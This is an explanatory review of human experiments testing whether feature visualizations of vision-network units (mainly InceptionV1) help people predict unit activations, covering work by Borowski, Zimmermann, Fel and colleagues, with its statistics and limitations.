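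They also used the method to test whether single units are special. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of the same channels. The mixtures contained exactly the same information but detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, which is good evidence that looking at single units makes sense. *Feature Visualization* reports a similar impression from looking at images, where random mixtures often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. The fact that mixtures often seemed interpretable could also be a sign that people find meaning in these pictures too readily.

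Bau and colleagues used people only to check the labels. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform saw 15 photographs, with the patches that most activated a unit highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those patches. For the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which an earlier group of raters had agreed with the human label. No rater saw a synthetic image or had to predict how a unit would respond to a new photograph.

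*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, describes the method as turning qualitative visualizations into quantitative measurements. More precisely, the method replaces the visualizations with labels. It measures how well a unit matches a concept in the dataset, so a unit that detects something not in the dataset's list of concepts scores badly, however clear its synthetic image. The high-low frequency detectors, which were unexpected, would probably score badly for this reason.

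### What earlier studies asked people

Researchers had begun to test other explanation methods with people. Borowski and colleagues list 14 such studies besides their own. The earliest is from 2017 and ten are from 2020, so controlled experiments of this kind were fairly new for the whole field. Half used only text or tables of data, and the other half included images or questions about images.

All 14 studies tested explanations of a model's final output, and none tested explanations of hidden units. Participants typically saw a saliency map, or a list of the words or table entries that had influenced a decision. They then had to predict the model's answer, spot its mistakes or say which explanation they preferred. According to Borowski and colleagues' table, explanations helped in five studies, helped partly in four and didn't help in three. The other two compared methods without measuring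 whether any of them helped.

These results were a reason to be careful with attractive pictures. In one of the studies, described by Leavitt and Morcos, saliency maps did not help people predict the behaviour of a model that answers questions about images. In another, the maps helped only slightly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested explanations for models that classify text and tables. Borowski and colleagues report that its participants' ratings of how helpful an explanation was did not predict how well they performed with it. If that also holds for synthetic images, a researcher's feeling of having understood a unit is weak evidence that they have.

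It is easier to calculate a score without involving people, but such scores can disagree with human performance. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) showed 62 participants partly hidden photographs of angry and happy faces. They used three saliency methods to select the most important pixels, and left between 5% and 60% of the pixels visible. Participants recognised the emotion best with guided backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient. When they gave the same partly hidden faces to the classifier, no method was clearly best, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

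The experiment is a useful warning, but it has weaknesses. The classifier had only two emotions to choose from and was right for only about 59% of the complete photographs, so its performance was a poor standard for comparison. Participants had to recognise an emotion rather than predict the classifier's answer, so a method that only revealed the outlines of the mouth and eyes could have done well without explaining anything about the classifier. Guided backpropagation also seemed to make people more likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

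Experiments with people take time and money, and they may also need ethical approval, as Doshi-Velez and Kim mention in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). One later study of hidden units cost $12,000, according to *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). But cost is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, because Borowski and colleagues' first experiment had only ten participants. Researchers also lacked a question with a clear right answer to ask about hidden units, which probably mattered more.

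### Predicting what the network will do

In February 2017, nine months before *Feature Visualization* appeared, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much interpretability research relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They set out three ways to evaluate explanations. Researchers can have experts use them in a real task, such as a medical diagnosis, have ordinary participants use them in a simplified task, or calculate a substitute measure, preferably one that experiments with people have already validated.

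One of their simplified tasks is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For a hidden unit, this task can be scored without an agreed description of what the unit represents. Nobody knows for certain whether a unit represents fur or dogs' heads, but a prediction about which of two photographs activates it more can be checked by running both through the network.

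People find it hard to guess an activation as a number because they have no sense of what a value such as 3.7 means. They can more easily judge which of two photographs will produce the higher activation. Psychologists call this task a two-alternative forced choice, and random guessing is correct 50% of the time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a "binary forced choice", in which people pick the better of two explanations, but that task measures what people prefer rather than what they have understood.

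To do well at forward simulation, people need images that represent the unit faithfully and that they can understand. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) counts forward simulation among the tasks that can provide evidence of faithfulness. But a poor result is ambiguous, because the images may misrepresent the unit, or they may be accurate but in a form people can't use.

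The percentage of correct answers also depends on the task. Two photographs at opposite ends of a unit's range are easier to tell apart than two that excite it almost equally. Hase and Bansal noted in 2020 that researchers had implemented forward simulation in many ways and had not agreed on a procedure. A score of 80% therefore means little unless other participants do the same task with different images, or with none.

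Leavitt and Morcos made the general case for such experiments in October 2020, probably too late to have influenced the first one. They argued that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. Their main example was saliency maps. Other researchers had replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Because edges are meaningful to people, the maps looked convincing even when they contained little information about the network.

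Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into claims that could be proved false. They showed how to strengthen such a claim step by step. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding some reveals little about whether they matter. A much stronger prediction specifies an experiment, its result and the size of the effect: removing curve-selective neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are.

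*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to more recent research. It finds that work on causes and mechanisms now produces falsifiable hypotheses more often, though usually weak or moderate ones. Debugging a network this way would also require units with a stable causal role and interventions with predictable effects.

The claim that feature visualization images help people understand a network is vague, but a more specific version would be falsifiable: that people are better at forward simulation, meaning predicting how the network will respond to an input, when they are shown synthetic images than when they are shown natural exemplars.

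## What did the first controlled experiment with people find?

In October 2020, Borowski and colleagues at the University of Tübingen posted the first test of this claim, and the result went against it. They had included photographs only as a simple baseline, and were surprised when people did better with them. Participants predicted which of two new photographs would excite a unit more. They were right in 82% of cases after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing natural exemplars, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper appeared in May 2021 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

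### One trial

The participant sits in a darkened room, 60 centimetres from a monitor, with their chin on a rest. The screen shows nine images on the right that strongly activate one unit of InceptionV1, and nine on the left that produce an extremely low activation in the same unit. These 18 reference images are either all synthetic or all photographs.

Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One strongly excites the unit, and the other produces one of the unit's lowest activations in the dataset. The participant has to pick the one that excites the unit, but doesn't need to name what the unit detects. On their project page, the researchers ask more simply which of the two images in the middle looks more like those on the right. For participants who knew nothing about neural networks, the researchers called the images on the right the "favorite images" of a computer program.

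Below each query image are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. With one click on a number, participants choose that image and rate their confidence, from "not confident" to "very confident". They have no time limit, but the computer records how long they take to answer. A green box then marks the correct image, and the next trial shows a different unit.

Some trials were easy. Everybody answered correctly for one kind of unit, where the images on one side showed food and those on the other showed cats. Other trials were hard because the reference images had little in common, or because each query image resembled something on both sides.

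A two-alternative forced choice like this one makes guessing easy to account for. If participants saw one photograph at a time and answered yes or no, their scores would depend on how readily they said yes. When participants must choose one of $m$ options, the guessing rate is normally $1/m$, as *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* explains.

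### Choosing the units and the photographs

Borowski and colleagues wanted participants to do as well as possible, so that the scores would approximate an upper limit on how much the images can help. They therefore used query images from opposite ends of a unit's activation range. They also showed nine reference images per side because participants in a pilot preferred nine to four.

They also wanted a result that holds for the network in general, so they chose most units at random. They took one from each of the four parallel branches in each of the nine Inception modules, which gave 36 units. They then added nine hand-picked units, one per module, whose synthetic images looked easy to interpret. Most of these nine came from a selection that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had published in 2017. The first experiment used 45 units in total.

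To find photographs for a unit, the team ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network and ranked them by the unit's average activation. They planned to use the 200 highest and the 200 lowest, enough for 20 sets that each had nine reference images and one query image from each end of the ranking. Different participants saw different sets, so that the result would not depend on a few particular pictures.

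After the experiments, the researchers found a bug in the program that assembled the sets. It should have put every 20th image of the ranking into the same set, but it took every tenth, so they used only 110 of the 200 images at each end. The strongly activating query image came from ranks 91 to 110, not from the very top as intended. The other query image still came from the 20 lowest.

The bug probably did little harm. An image at rank 110 of 50,000 is still in the top 0.3%, and the correct answers came from the same ranks whether the reference images were synthetic or natural. If anything, the bug made the task slightly harder than planned in both conditions.

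The synthetic images came from the 2017 recipe, with its published settings.

### The first experiment

Ten people took part in Experiment I. All knew about convolutional networks, nine had at least heard or read about feature visualization, and three of those nine had used it. None knew the purpose of the study. Each participant judged all 45 units three times, once with synthetic reference images, once with photographs, and once with no reference images. The query images were different each time.

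| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% |
| Synthetic | 82% ± 4 |
| Photographs | 92% ± 2 |

The number after ± is two standard errors, which measure how much the average could vary with a different group of participants. Each condition had 450 main trials, so participants made roughly 81 mistakes with synthetic images and 36 with photographs.

Without reference images, people did little better than chance, so clues in the query images, such as which photograph had the clearer object, did not help much. Nearly all of the improvement in the other conditions must therefore have come from the reference images, which means the synthetic images contain useful information about what a unit responds to.

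When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and they were very confident much more often.

The team mixed in trials with an obvious answer, in which one of the query images was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed only 2 of these 180 trials, so most of their mistakes in the main trials must have had causes other than inattention.

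Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in most layers and across the four branches. The first and last modules seemed slightly harder than the rest with both kinds of image. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work better in the early layers, where units respond to simple patterns such as stripes, but they found no such trend. For one unit in the first module, the photographs clearly contrasted horizontal and vertical stripes, whereas the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. The team suspected that the diversity term and using the same settings for every layer had made these images worse. Even so, seven of the ten participants chose correctly for this unit with synthetic images, compared with eight with photographs.

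### What a score of 82% means

A score of 82% doesn't mean that people understood 82% of the units, because half of all guesses are right. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a proportion $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The proportion of correct answers is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p - 1$$

This is a standard correction for guessing. *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory*, for example, uses it for a task in which people choose between two colours. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* gives the general form $(p-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the guessing rate. The two formulas are the same when $\gamma$ is one half.

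Borowski and colleagues report only uncorrected scores. Applying the formula to them gives 64% for synthetic images ($2 \times 0.82 - 1$) and 84% for photographs ($2 \times 0.92 - 1$). This would mean that participants had to guess in 36% of the trials with synthetic images and 16% of those with photographs. The correction also doubles the uncertainty, from ±4 to ±8 percentage points.

This is a simple model, and it is probably wrong in detail. People often have a hunch, which is neither knowledge nor a coin flip. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, calls the idea behind the correction "high-threshold theory" and contrasts it with signal detection theory. In signal detection theory, each query image gives the participant a noisy impression of how well it fits, and they choose the image with the stronger impression. If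 the noise follows a bell curve, the proportion correct is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $d'$ is the average difference between the two impressions, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 82% corresponds to $d' \approx 1.3$ and 92% to $d' \approx 2.0$. Photographs are about 1.5 times as informative as synthetic images by this measure, and about 1.3 times by the guessing model. Both measures rise with the proportion correct, so both put photographs ahead, but the ratios are only rough.

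The average also doesn't show how much the units differed. Participants might have found every unit moderately difficult, or most units obvious and a few hopeless. Scores for single units ranged from four to ten correct answers out of ten, which suggests that the units differed a lot, though ten answers per unit is very few.

### Fewer images and less experienced participants

In 2020, people who published feature visualizations often showed a single image per unit, and rarely showed minimally activating images. Experiment I used nine of each, so its scores might not apply to what readers of those publications usually see. Some participants also mentioned that the minimally activating images had helped them a great deal. Experiment II therefore compared four displays:

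- one maximally activating image
- one maximally and one minimally activating image
- nine maximally activating images
- nine of each, as in Experiment I.

The experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 non-experts. It covered 80 randomly chosen units from five of the nine Inception modules. Every participant judged 20 units with each display, once with photographs and once with synthetic images. The experiment had no condition without reference images.

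Photographs led to higher scores with all four displays. The paper gives exact numbers for the smallest and the largest:

| Display | Synthetic | Photographs | Synthetic, corrected for guessing | Photographs, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One maximally activating image | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 | 28% | 46% |
| Nine of each | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 | 44% | 82% |

(The paper's abstract gives 65% instead of 64% for a single synthetic image.)

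Participants still did better with one photograph than with one synthetic image. This is surprising, because a photograph should be most ambiguous when the viewer has no others to compare it with. The difference is less certain than in the full display, since the two ranges meet at 69%.

Adding more images raised the score by 18 percentage points for photographs but by only 8 for synthetic images. A plausible explanation is that the nine photographs differ in almost everything except what excites the unit, so comparing them quickly narrows down the possibilities. The synthetic images all share the peculiar style of the procedure that made them, and the differences added by the diversity term don't necessarily help viewers work out what excites the unit.

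Borowski and colleagues describe the full display as a replication of Experiment I. The score for photographs was almost the same, but the score for synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. The choice of units might explain the drop. According to the paper's lists, only 20 of the 80 units had also been in Experiment I, and none of the hand-picked ones were included. The participants' lack of expertise is a less likely reason, because experts did no better. It seems safe to conclude that photographs were more helpful, but not that the difference is exactly ten or nineteen points.

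### Experts and hand-picked units

Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (p = 0.44), although Borowski and colleagues had expected them to. Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images, by about the same amount (p = 0.53 for a difference between the groups). With only 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of expertise, but it should have detected an effect if years of working with these networks made synthetic images much easier to read.

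The team also divided the experts by how well they knew feature visualization. Those with more experience did worse with synthetic images in Experiment I and better in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups contained just one person, so the opposite trends are probably noise. Experts in computational neuroscience, who often know similar images from research on animals, did about as well as those in machine learning.

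The results for the hand-picked units bear on Kriegeskorte's worry that published images are unrepresentative. Participants did slightly better on these units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant for photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18) alone. It was significant when both kinds of image were analysed together (p = 0.035). The researchers conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small.

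Random units were not much harder to predict than those the researchers had chosen for their clear images. This is mostly good news for feature visualization, but it also suggests that researchers are not very good at telling which synthetic images will help other people.

The advantage of photographs did not hold for every unit, so anyone who wants to understand a particular unit can't assume that photographs will be the better choice. For one unit in mixed4d, nine of ten participants chose correctly with photographs and only four with synthetic images, while for another in mixed5b those numbers were reversed. The team thought that the difficult sets of images were too varied for people to find what they had in common.

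### Did participants find the images intuitive?

At the start of both experiments, participants saw synthetic images for three units next to photographs that strongly excited the same units. They used a slider to rate how well the synthetic images explained the photographs, from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). The three units came from the hand-picked selection of 2017, which should have led to favourable ratings, but the average was still close to neutral and individual ratings varied widely. In Experiment II, participants rated the same three units again at the end, after seeing synthetic images for 80 units. The ratings improved significantly for only one of the three.

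In interviews, participants said they had relied on colours, edges, repeated patterns, the direction of lines and small objects. Most had changed their strategy during the experiment, and the lay participants in particular found the feedback helpful. A few described the synthetic images as exhausting to understand. Four said their gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought.

The researchers admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and that they don't know how participants did it. So a correct prediction shows that the reference images contained usable information, but not that the participant could have described what the unit detects.

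### Ten times the activation

The synthetic images excited the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. This is partly expected, because the channel objective tends to fill the whole image with one pattern, such as dog snouts, and photographs don't repeat a pattern that way. But it means the two kinds of reference image differed in how strongly they excited the units, as well as in origin.

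Borowski and colleagues tested whether they could make the comparison more equal by stopping the optimisation as soon as the synthetic images reached the activation of the photographs. These images had much less colour contrast, showed hardly anything meaningful and looked no more like photographs. This is the team's own impression, because participants never saw the images, but it suggests that synthetic images with lower activation would have done worse.

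The early images also show that strong activation isn't enough to make an image informative. They excited the units as much as some of the best photographs in the dataset, but people could see little in them. Something in the long optimisation that follows makes the features visible, but the optimisation also pushes the activation far beyond anything the network produces for real photographs. This gap in activation comes from the way people use feature visualization, not from a flaw in the experiment, and it may well be one reason the synthetic images were less helpful.

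### Few participants, one network and extreme photographs

The groups of 10 and 23 participants were small, but each participant completed many trials and saw both kinds of image, so differences in ability largely cancel out. Participants could have learned something about a unit from the photographs and used it later with the synthetic images. The team varied the order to balance this, and any such learning should have made the gap smaller. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the comparison online with separate groups of 130 people, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

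The small number of units tested is a more serious limit. The two experiments together covered 105 different units, about 2% of the channels that the nine modules output. The error ranges describe differences between participants, not between units. The sharp drop for synthetic images between the experiments suggests that the choice of units can matter.

All of these units belonged to one network, InceptionV1, and all the synthetic images came from one method. Borowski and colleagues say that the results may not apply to other methods, and that adjusting the settings for each layer might have produced better images. InceptionV1 had a reputation for being especially easy to interpret, but other researchers had found deeper networks more interpretable, so it is hard to say whether using it raised or lowered the scores.

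The scores are probably too optimistic for everyday use because the query images were extreme. People who study a network usually want to know how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, most of which lie between the extremes and are harder to tell apart. The researchers warn that even the finding that synthetic images help might not hold in a less favourable setting. Later experiments used less extreme photographs and other networks.

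### Ruling out the wrong answer

Some participants said they often worked by elimination. If one query image clearly resembled the minimally activating images, they chose the other without having to understand what activates the unit.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do with this strategy. They used a later version of the task with two other networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the minimally activating photographs but replaced the maximally activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give little or no information about what the unit prefers. If the task measured only how well people understand the preferred feature, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

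Colin and colleagues conclude that the task overstates how well people understand units, and by a different amount for each network. This is a serious problem for comparing networks, but it matters less for comparing two kinds of image within the same network, because participants could use elimination with both. Elimination also can't explain the whole advantage of photographs in the Tübingen experiment, because participants did better with photographs even when the display contained no minimally activating images. But it could have widened the gap in the full display, if minimally activating photographs are easier to use for elimination than synthetic ones.

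Answering by elimination is also legitimate. Someone who can tell which photographs activate a unit only weakly has learned something true about it and made a correct prediction, but has learned less than a score of 92% might suggest.

### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

One might expect photographs to prepare participants better than synthetic images, because the query images were also photographs. Participants could match colours, backgrounds and types of object, which is harder when the reference images don't resemble anything real.

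Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that natural images are the right test because people mainly want to explain how networks respond to them. They add that supporters of feature visualization had presented its independence from natural images as an advantage, because synthetic images were supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. If they do, people should be able to use that knowledge to make better predictions about photographs.

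This result is a convincing response to the claim that synthetic images help people predict a network's behaviour. Photographs are the better choice for making such predictions, whatever the reason for their advantage. There is also some evidence that participants weren't just recognising the same class of object. For their follow-up study, Zimmermann and colleagues checked 18 of the units from Experiment I and found that the reference photographs rarely had the same ImageNet label as the query image. However, some ImageNet classes are so similar that photographs with different labels can still look much alike.

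The reply is weaker on what causes a unit to respond. Suppose a unit responds to branches, and the photographs that activate it most all show birds on branches. A participant who wrongly believes the unit detects birds will still pick the right query image, because it also shows a bird on a branch. Both query images come from the same collection as the reference photographs, so things that usually appear together in the references also appear together in the correct answer. A synthetic image that showed only branches would give the participant a more accurate idea of the unit without improving their score.

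Borowski (2022) concludes in a doctoral thesis on this work, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics*, that different claims about an explanation method need experiments suited to them. An experiment would have to separate the bird from the branch to identify the mistaken participant, for instance by covering one of them.

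## Do the images show people what causes a unit to respond?

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues ran such an experiment by covering parts of photographs. Participants predicted the effect slightly better with synthetic images than with no reference images, but not measurably better than with photographs. The team says that comments on the first experiment, including some from Chris Olah, prompted the new one.

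### From causes to predictions

Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when that cause disappears. For example, if the unit that responds to branches is shown a photograph of a bird on a branch, a person who thinks it detects birds will expect covering the bird to reduce its activation most, while a person who understands the unit will expect covering the branch to do so. Both people would have picked the same query image in the 2020 task, but here they make opposite predictions. If optimisation separates causes from correlates, and people can see the result, then synthetic images should prepare them best for this task.

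Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a more demanding version, in which people see a model's input, its output and an explanation, and must say how to change the input to get a different output. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified this to a choice between two changes, which made the task easy to score and to run with hundreds of people.

### Two copies of one photograph

The participant sees nine reference images on the left, all of which strongly excite the unit, with no minimally activating images this time. The right side shows a photograph that also excites the unit very strongly, with two copies of it below. Each copy has a 90×90-pixel square covered with a uniform patch in the average colour of the pixels underneath. The participant picks the copy that the unit still responds to more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The instructions ask which image a machine "favors" more, without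 mentioning units or activations.

To place the squares, the team tried every possible position on the photograph and measured the unit's activation each time. If $x_p$ is the photograph with a square at position $p$, the positions in the two copies are

$$p_{\text{high}} = \underset{p}{\arg\max}\; a(x_p), \qquad p_{\text{low}} = \underset{p}{\arg\min}\; a(x_p)$$

The copy with the square at $p_{\text{high}}$ is the correct answer. For the branch unit, the square in that copy might cover sky or the bird, while the square in the other copy covers the branch. Choosing the two extremes makes the difference in activation between the copies as large as a square of this size allows.

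A photograph with a grey or brown square on it is slightly unnatural, so the network might process it differently from ordinary photographs. The team compared the classifier's five most probable classes with and without the square, and the two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the photographs. This result is reassuring, but the test is fairly lenient, since two lists can overlap without having the same class at the top. The test also covers only the network's final output, so a unit in an early layer could still respond to the edges of the square.

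The 18 units came from InceptionV1, one from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each of the nine modules. All had been in Borowski's Experiment I. The photographs came from a random half of the training set, about 600,000 images. For each unit, the team used the 20 most activating photographs as query images and the next most activating ones as references.

### Five kinds of help

The experiment compared five conditions:

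- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method and a diversity term.
- **Natural:** nine photographs that strongly excite the unit.
- **Mixed:** five such photographs and four synthetic images.
- **Blurred:** the nine photographs from the natural condition, blurred everywhere except in one square.
- **None:** no reference images.

The mixed condition is closest to how researchers work, since they often look at both kinds of image together. It might also combine the precision of synthetic images with the familiarity of photographs.

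The blurred condition was meant to make photographs more informative about what causes a unit to respond. The sharp square was the same size as the covering squares, and the team placed it where it kept the unit's activation highest, so the references showed which part of each photograph mattered most. If the top photographs for the branch unit all show birds on branches, viewers can't tell from plain photographs whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, but the blurred versions should show nine sharp pieces of branch.

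### Could the online participants be trusted?

The team recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each person saw only one kind of reference image, so other researchers can add a new kind without repeating the whole experiment.

People who work quickly for a small payment may click at random, so the team set rules for excluding them before collecting the data. Participants had to:

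- get all four practice trials right within five attempts (except in the condition without references, where the practice trials had no obvious answer);
- get at least two of three very easy trials right, which the program hid among the main ones;
- choose each side at least once;
- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions;
- take between 90 and 900 seconds overall.

The minimum times were shorter for people without reference images. The analysis includes 50 people per condition who met all the rules. Each completed 18 main trials, giving 900 answers per condition.

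The team had also checked beforehand whether the advantage of photographs found in the laboratory would appear with online participants. They used the original task, with nine units from the 3×3 branch and 130 people for each kind of reference image. They chose that number to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. The gap between photographs (84% ± 3) and synthetic images (65% ± 3) was about twice as large as in the laboratory.

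The second experiment repeats the 2020 result with 26 times as many people as the first, but largely the same researchers ran both, so it is not an independent confirmation. It also suggests that if two kinds of image turn out equally helpful in the covering task, the reason is probably not that online participants are too careless for a difference to show.

### About one more correct answer in 18

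The table lists the results together with two simple rules that need no reference images. The number after ± is again two standard errors.

| Basis for the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| No reference images | 60% ± 3 |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the more uniform area | 63% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred references | 66% to 67% |
| Synthetic references | 67% ± 4 |

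The abstract of the published paper gives 68% for synthetic images. Each kind of reference image led to significantly better results than having no reference images, but the four kinds did not differ significantly from one another.

The improvement is small. Out of 18 trials, people without reference images got about 11 right and people with synthetic images about 12. Corrected for guessing ($2p - 1$), the scores are 20% and 34%. In Borowski's first experiment, reference images raised accuracy from near chance to 82% or 92%.

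To check whether the online participants had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood the task, the two lead authors, who had devised it, answered all 180 combinations of unit and query image in every condition. They scored only one to six percentage points higher than the participants. They saw the same photographs several times and had already labelled the main objects in them, so their scores are not a clean upper limit on what people can do. Both advantages should have helped them, however, which makes the small gap more striking. The participants also took about four to nine seconds per trial, and longer when they had reference images, which random clicking would not explain.

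### What people can guess from the photograph alone

People without any reference images still beat chance, because the query photograph itself contains clues. Units in a network that classifies objects often respond to objects, so covering the main object tends to lower the activation more than covering the background.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested several rules based on such clues. For the main-object rule, three of the researchers judged which square hid less of the most prominent object. In 58 of the 180 trials they had no clear answer, often because the photograph had no single main object, and a coin flip replaced their choice in the analysis. Averaged over the three researchers, the rule was right 63% of the time. The other rule that reached 63% requires no human judgment. It picks the copy whose square covers pixels that vary less, such as a patch of blue sky.

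Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet both score within four points of the people who saw nine images of what excites it. If the three researchers take a majority vote in each trial, the main-object rule gets 70% correct, which is higher than the average score in any of the online groups. A direct comparison would be unfair, because majority votes usually beat individuals and might have improved the participants' results too, but the score still shows how well people can do without knowing which unit the question is about.

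The participants' individual choices fit this picture. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. If two people agree in 70% of the trials and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.4. The averages for pairs of participants, and for participants paired with the simple rules, were at most 0.40.

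That is modest, but more than accuracy alone would produce. If two people were each right 67% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in $0.67^2 + 0.33^2 \approx 56\%$ of trials, for a kappa of about 0.12. Values well above this mean that people shared some of their mistakes. Among the rules, participants agreed most with one that used DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a photograph, and always kept the more eye-catching area visible. Many participants probably did something similar when they could not get a better idea from the reference images.

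People who saw only synthetic images agreed with each other less than people who saw unaltered photographs, either alone or mixed with synthetic images. The team suspects that people pick up more consistent information from photographs because they are used to looking at them.

### Easy units and hard ones

Scores varied more with the unit than with the kind of reference image. Participants did very well on unit 743 of mixed5a, which seems to respond to a combination of yellow and black that is easy to spot in both the reference and query images. For many other units, they scored close to the average or barely above chance. For unit 430 of mixed3b, they scored clearly below chance, so they must have shared a wrong idea of what mattered. They may have tried to keep the main object visible while the unit was responding to something else. The reference images did little to correct them, because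 it was hard to see what these images had in common.

Scores for the same unit also varied a lot between query photographs, although some of that variation is noise because there were only five people per set of images and condition.

Part of the variation came from how much the squares changed the activation. The team measured this as

$$\frac{a(x_{p_{\text{high}}}) - a(x_{p_{\text{low}}})}{a(x)}$$

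If a photograph gives an activation of 10, which falls to 9 with a square over the sky and to 4 with a square over the branch, the relative difference is 0.5. Participants tended to do better when the relative difference was larger, especially for units in the pooling branch. It varied widely, even though all the query photographs were among those that activated the unit most strongly. In some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally, so even someone who understood the unit well might have struggled to choose.

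### Does a tie count against the synthetic images?

If the argument about causes were right, synthetic images should have done better than photographs in this kind of task, but they did not. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the images give people no more causal understanding than much simpler alternatives do, which is a fair description of what they measured.

It is weaker evidence that no advantage exists. The error ranges were three to five points per condition, so a real lead of about five points for either kind of image could have gone unnoticed. Such a lead would be large compared with the seven-point difference between synthetic images and no images. The ranges also describe differences between participants, not between units. With only 18 units, another selection could have given a somewhat different result.

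The results from the blurred condition are a reason to suspect the task. The references in that condition nearly revealed the answer by showing nine examples of the region that matters most to the unit, yet people did no better with them than with plain photographs. Either people cannot work out what nine such regions have in common, or any explanation can help only a little in the covering task. The two lead authors' low scores are compatible with both possibilities.

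The large lead that photographs had in the earlier task also disappeared. This may be because both options now come from the same photograph, so participants gain nothing by matching objects, colours or backgrounds with the references. Such matching may well have produced some of that lead, as critics of the earlier task would expect. But if the covering task is insensitive, it would hide an advantage of either photographs or synthetic images.

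The squares are probably a large part of the problem. Their sides are 40% as long as the photograph's, so each covers 16% of its area. The team gives the example that synthetic images should reveal whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face. In many photographs, a square this large would hide both, so participants would give the same answer whichever they thought the unit responded to. Units that respond to a texture such as fur pose a different problem, because if the fur fills the photograph, a square removes about the same amount of it wherever it goes.

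Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that squares of a fixed size limit the precision of the test, and suggest more complex interventions for future work. One could, for instance, cover only the eye by following its outline. Interventions can also test the interpretation itself instead of the person's choice between two copies. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes such a test for individual neurons, which constructs images from a hypothesis about what a neuron responds to and then checks whether its activation changes as expected.

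### Later tests

Later experiments broadly support the finding that images made with the 2017 method add little to what people can guess from the photograph. But those that repeated the covering task did not compare synthetic images with photographs, so the evidence that the two help people about equally still comes from the 2021 study.

The closest repetition is *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, by Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023). They studied class units, such as "broccoli" and "hot dog", in the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50 and in a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. In a pilot with 42 people, they placed the squares as Zimmermann's team had. Participants without reference images were right in 83% of trials, because the square that left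 the activation highest often lay on the background.

For the main experiment, Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square to another part of the same object, or to an object of a different class, so both copies now had something important covered. They analysed answers from 174 people, who each saw 19 classes in all three networks. Those who saw images made with the 2017 method did not do significantly better than those who saw none, but images from the team's own newer method, MACO, did help.

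This looks like a disagreement with the 2021 study, where synthetic images did beat no images, but the sizes of the two effects are similar. Fel and colleagues report their results as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Their figures imply an advantage of 0.26 for the 2017 method over no images. For the 2021 scores, the same measure gives

$$\ln\frac{0.67}{0.33} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.30$$

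The comparison is rough because the tasks and networks differ and the 2023 analysis also adjusts for differences between participants and classes. Still, both experiments are compatible with a small benefit that is hard to distinguish from no benefit.

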